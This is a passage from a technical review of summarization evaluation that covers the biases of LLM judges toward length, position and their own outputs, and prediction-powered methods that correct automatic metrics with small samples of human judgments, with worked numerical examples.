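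Some researchers argue that agreement with people is weak support if the human ratings are themselves doubtful or measure something else. SummEval's raters marked fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies had judges rate it from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, one summary at a time or in pairs, and with different definitions or none. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on SummEval with the same five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7, and reports that the range of numbers biases judges. Narayanan's results partly answer the doubt about human ratings, because larger models agreed more with the experts, which would be surprising if the experts' ratings measured nothing. But those results can't settle whether the experts or the crowd workers are right.

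Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges follow their own idea of a quality instead of the definition in the prompt, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues found less of this mixing. They measured how closely a rater's marks for different qualities agree, averaged over all pairs of qualities, and got 0.45 for the crowd workers, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. The two models therefore separate the qualities about as sharply as the experts do, but in a different pattern. For example, the experts' marks for consistency and fluency tend to rise together, while Gemma's tend to move in opposite directions.

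The objection about scale is that judges may have been trained on public datasets such as SummEval, which would inflate their agreement with the published ratings. Testing on new articles avoids this problem but requires new human ratings. On cost, Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people, but they note that researchers once praised online crowd work for the same reason, before the quality of its data declined. They also worry about people losing work and about energy use. These are reasons to hesitate over using judges widely, but they don't bear on whether a judge's marks are accurate.

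### Whether the judges' preferences act as noise or system bias

Chehbouni and colleagues also list known preferences of LLM judges, such as for longer answers or those in a certain position. These preferences do less harm if they cancel out when researchers average scores over documents.

A judge's preference for longer summaries mostly doesn't average out over many articles, because systems tend to have habitual lengths. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the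 longer one won 57%. Some longer summaries may have been better, since they can hold more facts, and the study has no human ratings to check this. But whatever part of the preference is error favors systems that write longer summaries, and controlling length removed most of the preference.

A judge's preference for one position adds noise if the order of the summaries is random, and system bias if one system always comes first. Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries in both orders and forced a choice. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge contradicted itself by picking the same position both times. It usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself on 53% of pairs, nearly always in favour of the first summary. A system always placed first would win those pairs and, if it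 were exactly as good as its rival, half of the rest, or about 76% in all.

Showing every pair in both orders removes the advantage a summary gets from its position. Contradictions fell by 44% to 65% when the judge could answer "equal" and assessed each quality before choosing. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, though.

A judge that favors or disfavors its own summaries has a system bias, and the direction varies. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared models' scores for their own summaries with other judges' scores and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own work and Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own. Zarei and colleagues used one model as both summarizer and judge and found no overall self-preference. The safest course is to use judges that wrote none of the summaries.

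Language models used as judges may also favour machine summaries over human ones. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgements comparing the two and found that judges' preference for machine summaries was stronger when those summaries shared fewer word sequences with the human one. This is nearly the reverse of ROUGE, which penalises rewording. The preference extended to summaries by small models. But when Liu and colleagues used the five models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* as judges, the results broadly matched the human verdict in favour of the human summaries. The order of human and machine was reversed only for some combinations of model and quality.

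## Using a metric together with a few human judgments

Scoring more documents does not correct a metric that favours one system. If we take people as the standard, the average of their judgments is right in the long run but varies a lot in small samples, as Wei and Jia showed. Researchers can combine the two by scoring every summary with the metric, having people judge a random sample, and using that sample to correct the metric's average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi call this prediction-powered evaluation, after a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions. Even a badly biased metric can reduce the number of human judgments needed.

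### Correcting the metric's average

Suppose systems A and B summarize the same documents. People judge both summaries of L documents chosen at random, and the metric scores both summaries of those documents and of U others. Let d be the human score of A's summary minus that of B's, and let f be the same difference in metric scores. Then:

estimated gap = average d on the judged documents + λ × (average f on the other documents − average f on the judged documents)

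The number λ converts metric points into points on the human scale. Here is an invented case with four judged documents and 400 others:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difference, d | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Metric difference, f | 8 | 8 | −12 | −12 | −2 |

On the 400 other documents, the average metric difference is −6, so the metric alone would put B ahead, while the four human comparisons put A ahead by 0.5. In the sample, a metric difference 20 points higher goes with a human difference 1 point higher on average, so λ is 1/20, or 0.05. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.05 × (−6 + 2), or 0.3. It is 0.2 lower than the human average because A's metric scores, relative to B's, were higher on the four judged documents than on the others.

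Suppose the metric scored A another 10 points lower on every document, perhaps because A paraphrases. The two metric averages would become −12 and −16, but their difference would still be −4 and the estimate would still be 0.3. System bias cancels because it affects the judged and unjudged documents equally.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The judged documents are a random sample, so the two averages of f have the same expected value, and the expected value of the correction is zero. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the expected value of the average of d, which is the true gap in human scores.

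### The share of judgments saved

The metric helps by reducing the scatter of the estimate. If U is much larger than L, the average of f on the unjudged documents is almost exact, and the variance of the estimate is the variance of d − λf divided by L. That variance is:

Var(d − λf) = Var(d) − 2λ Cov(d, f) + λ² Var(f)

It is smallest when λ = Cov(d, f) ÷ Var(f), the slope of the line that best predicts d from f. Substituting this value gives:

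variance of the estimate = Var(d) × (1 − r²) ÷ L

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences across documents. With human judgments alone, the variance is Var(d) ÷ L, so matching the variance of the combined estimate would take L ÷ (1 − r²) judged documents. The metric therefore reduces the number of judgments needed by a fraction r², or by r² × U ÷ (L + U) if U is not much larger than L.

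A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of documents people must judge by 9%, from 100 to 91. A correlation of 0.63 reduces it by 40%, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.71. A negative correlation of the same size, from a metric that tends to score the worse summary higher, gives the same reduction because λ is then negative.

This correlation measures how well the metric identifies the documents on which A beats B by more than usual. The systems' average quality gap and the metric's system bias don't affect r because they are the same on every document. In the earlier model of metric error, only the summaries' deviations (u) and the noise (e) vary between documents. With perfectly consistent judges, the share saved is u² ÷ (u² + e²).

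The saving is 1/17, or 6%, for the noisy metric in the first illustrative case, although its system-level correlation was 0.89 with 100 documents. The steadier metric in the third case would save 31%, although its system-level correlation was only 0.27. A metric that fails on individual summaries therefore saves little, even if it ranks systems well.

### The first measurements on summaries

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, first applied this kind of correction to generated text, including summaries. They estimated one system's average score instead of the gap between two systems. They also separated the judges' inconsistency from real differences between summaries:

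share saved = ρ² ÷ (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average score each summary would get from unlimited human judgments, and γ is the variance due to inconsistent judging divided by the variance in true quality. For ratings of overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of judgments needed.

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 judgments of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and of answers to questions. Using existing metrics reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7% to 13%, depending on the task, the system and the question put to the judges. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric and judgments has a lower worst-case variance than theirs, so a different formula would not help without further assumptions. On the question-answering task, ROUGE-L correlated well with human judgment across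 systems, but the correlation on single answers by one system was only 0.31. The square of 0.31 is about 10%, which is in the middle of the measured range of savings.

The savings on summaries may understate how useful ROUGE is for evaluating content, because the judges rated only the quality of the language. Similarity to a reference should reflect which facts a summary includes more than it reflects the summary's grammar.

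Better judgments would raise the savings. With perfectly consistent judges, the existing metrics would have saved 30% to 41% of the human judgments. Chaganty and colleagues also had workers edit each summary until it read well and used the amount of editing as the score. This reduced γ to 0.36 and raised the saving for one system from about 6% to 13%. But an edited summary cost about 40 cents and a rated one about 15, so needing fewer judgments does not by itself make an evaluation cheaper. The amount of editing may also measure something slightly different from a rating.

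### The saving ratio on six translation datasets

Gao, Sicilia and Shi applied the correction to the gap between two systems, which is what most researchers want to know. Their six datasets come from the WMT translation contests of 2022 to 2024. Each has human scores for 11 to 17 systems on 1,098 to 1,955 texts, and scores from 25 to 35 metrics. For each metric and each pair of systems, they squared the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores. They call the average over all pairs the metric's Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

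| Translation | Best metric | Its system-level Pearson | Its saving ratio | BLEU's system-level Pearson | BLEU's saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | MetricX | 0.94 | 0.155 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
| English to Russian | MetricX | 0.95 | 0.135 | 0.81 | 0.014 |
| Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 0.093 | 0.66 | 0.005 |
| English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 0.186 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
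| Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 0.101 | 0.94 | 0.016 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 0.92 | 0.124 | 0.90 | 0.043 |

The best metrics, all learned, rank systems almost as people do but save only 9% to 19% of the human judgments. BLEU has a system-level correlation of 0.94 on Japanese to English, but using it would save 1.6% of the judgments. On English to Chinese, prismSrc ranked systems worse than BLEU, with a system-level tau of 0.11 against 0.52, but it would save 7.4% of the judgments, compared with 0.3% for BLEU.

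The saving ratio is an approximation, so Gao and colleagues also measured directly how many judgments each metric saved. For each pair of systems, they found how many judged texts a significance test needed to detect the real difference 80% of the time, with and without the metric. Across metrics, the total number of judgments saved had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the saving ratio, depending on the dataset.

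The ratio describes how useful a metric is for comparing systems, but it ranks metrics much as measures of agreement on single items do. Its ranking is closest to that of a measure that pools the score differences from all texts and all pairs of systems into a single correlation. For Czech to Ukrainian translation, the two rankings of 25 metrics differ only by two swaps between neighbouring metrics. MetricX-24 comes first in both but only eighth by system-level tau.

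Prediction-powered evaluation also gives more reliable confidence intervals than a metric alone. GEMBA's own intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also narrower than intervals from the human judgments alone.

Judging both systems on the same texts often saves more human judgments than using a metric does. For English to German, using different texts for each system raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 128% on average, so people would have to judge about 2.3 times as many texts for the same precision. Using the same texts therefore saves about 56% of the judgments, compared with 15.5% for the best metric. By the same calculation, it saves more than the best metric on five of the six datasets.

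Matching also reduces how much the metric can help. Metric scores correlate better with human scores of one system's output than with the difference in human scores between two systems. This is probably because part of the correlation for one system comes from both scores being lower on difficult texts, and that effect partly cancels in the difference. Savings measured on one system's average, like those of Chaganty and colleagues, may therefore overstate the savings for comparisons between systems.

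### What the correction depends on

The correction removes the metric's bias relative to the people who judged the sample, but not any bias those people have. On SummEval, correcting the same metric with expert ratings could give a different gap than correcting it with crowd workers' ratings.

With very few judgments, the usual significance test also becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems, with 20 judged texts and 800 unjudged ones. The test should have found a difference in 5% of trials, but it found one in up to 12.3%, mainly because it ignores the error in estimating λ and the variances from only 20 texts. A permutation test, which reverses the sign of both differences for randomly chosen texts and recalculates λ each time, stayed close to 5%.

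The judged sample must also resemble the rest of the documents. If people judge only short articles and system A is unusually good at those, the human average will favour A, and the metric can correct this only as far as its scores reflect that advantage. For the same reason, a correction calculated for two older systems does not apply to a new one. Tuning systems to an automatic rater can also increase the rater's bias, as Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) note in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, so people have to judge summaries produced after the tuning.

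When the automatic judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the labelled sample can contain a different share of accurate summaries from the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the final score using the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect items. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's summaries as accurate. On a labelled sample, it passed 95% of the accurate summaries and 40% of the inaccurate ones. If p is the true share of accurate summaries, then 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.80, so p is about 0.73. The correction works as long as the judge's two pass rates are the same in the labelled sample and the rest.

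### Choosing which summaries people judge

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) have people judge a summary with higher probability when the automatic rater is more likely to be wrong about it. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each human correction to the automatic score by the summary's probability of being judged, so the correction counts four times if that probability was one in four.

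They also calculate when an automatic rater is too inaccurate to be worth using. In their method, which does not rescale the automatic scores, the rater's mean squared error must be below a fraction of the variance in human scores. That fraction is the cost of a human judgment divided by the combined cost of a human and an automatic one. If a human judgment costs 50 times as much as an automatic one, the limit is 50/51, or about 98%, of the variance.

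Their method helps most when some items are much harder for the automatic rater than others. On Seahorse, a collection of human-rated summaries, the automatic rater was weak, and the method produced small gains. Large gains also require predicting where the rater will fail, and Cong and colleagues could only weakly predict which summaries are easy for people but hard for language models.

Fisch and colleagues use a simpler version that divides the items into groups in advance and corrects each group separately, with its own λ. For example, one group might be summaries of news articles and another summaries of court rulings. This narrows the confidence interval if the metric is more accurate on one group than on another.

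*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates how often AI-written hospital discharge summaries are consistent with the patients' records. Its labels indicate whether the researchers had altered a patient's record, and no clinician reviewed the summaries. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method but can't show how much of clinicians' time the method would save.

Metrics can also be used only to decide what people should judge. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) chose which SummEval articles to evaluate based on the consistency of metric scores, and needed about 70% of the budget that random selection needed to reach the same result. That 30% saving is larger than any in the table of translation metrics, although the two are not directly comparable. However, the chosen articles are not a random sample, so the average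 gap on them may differ systematically from the gap on the whole test set.
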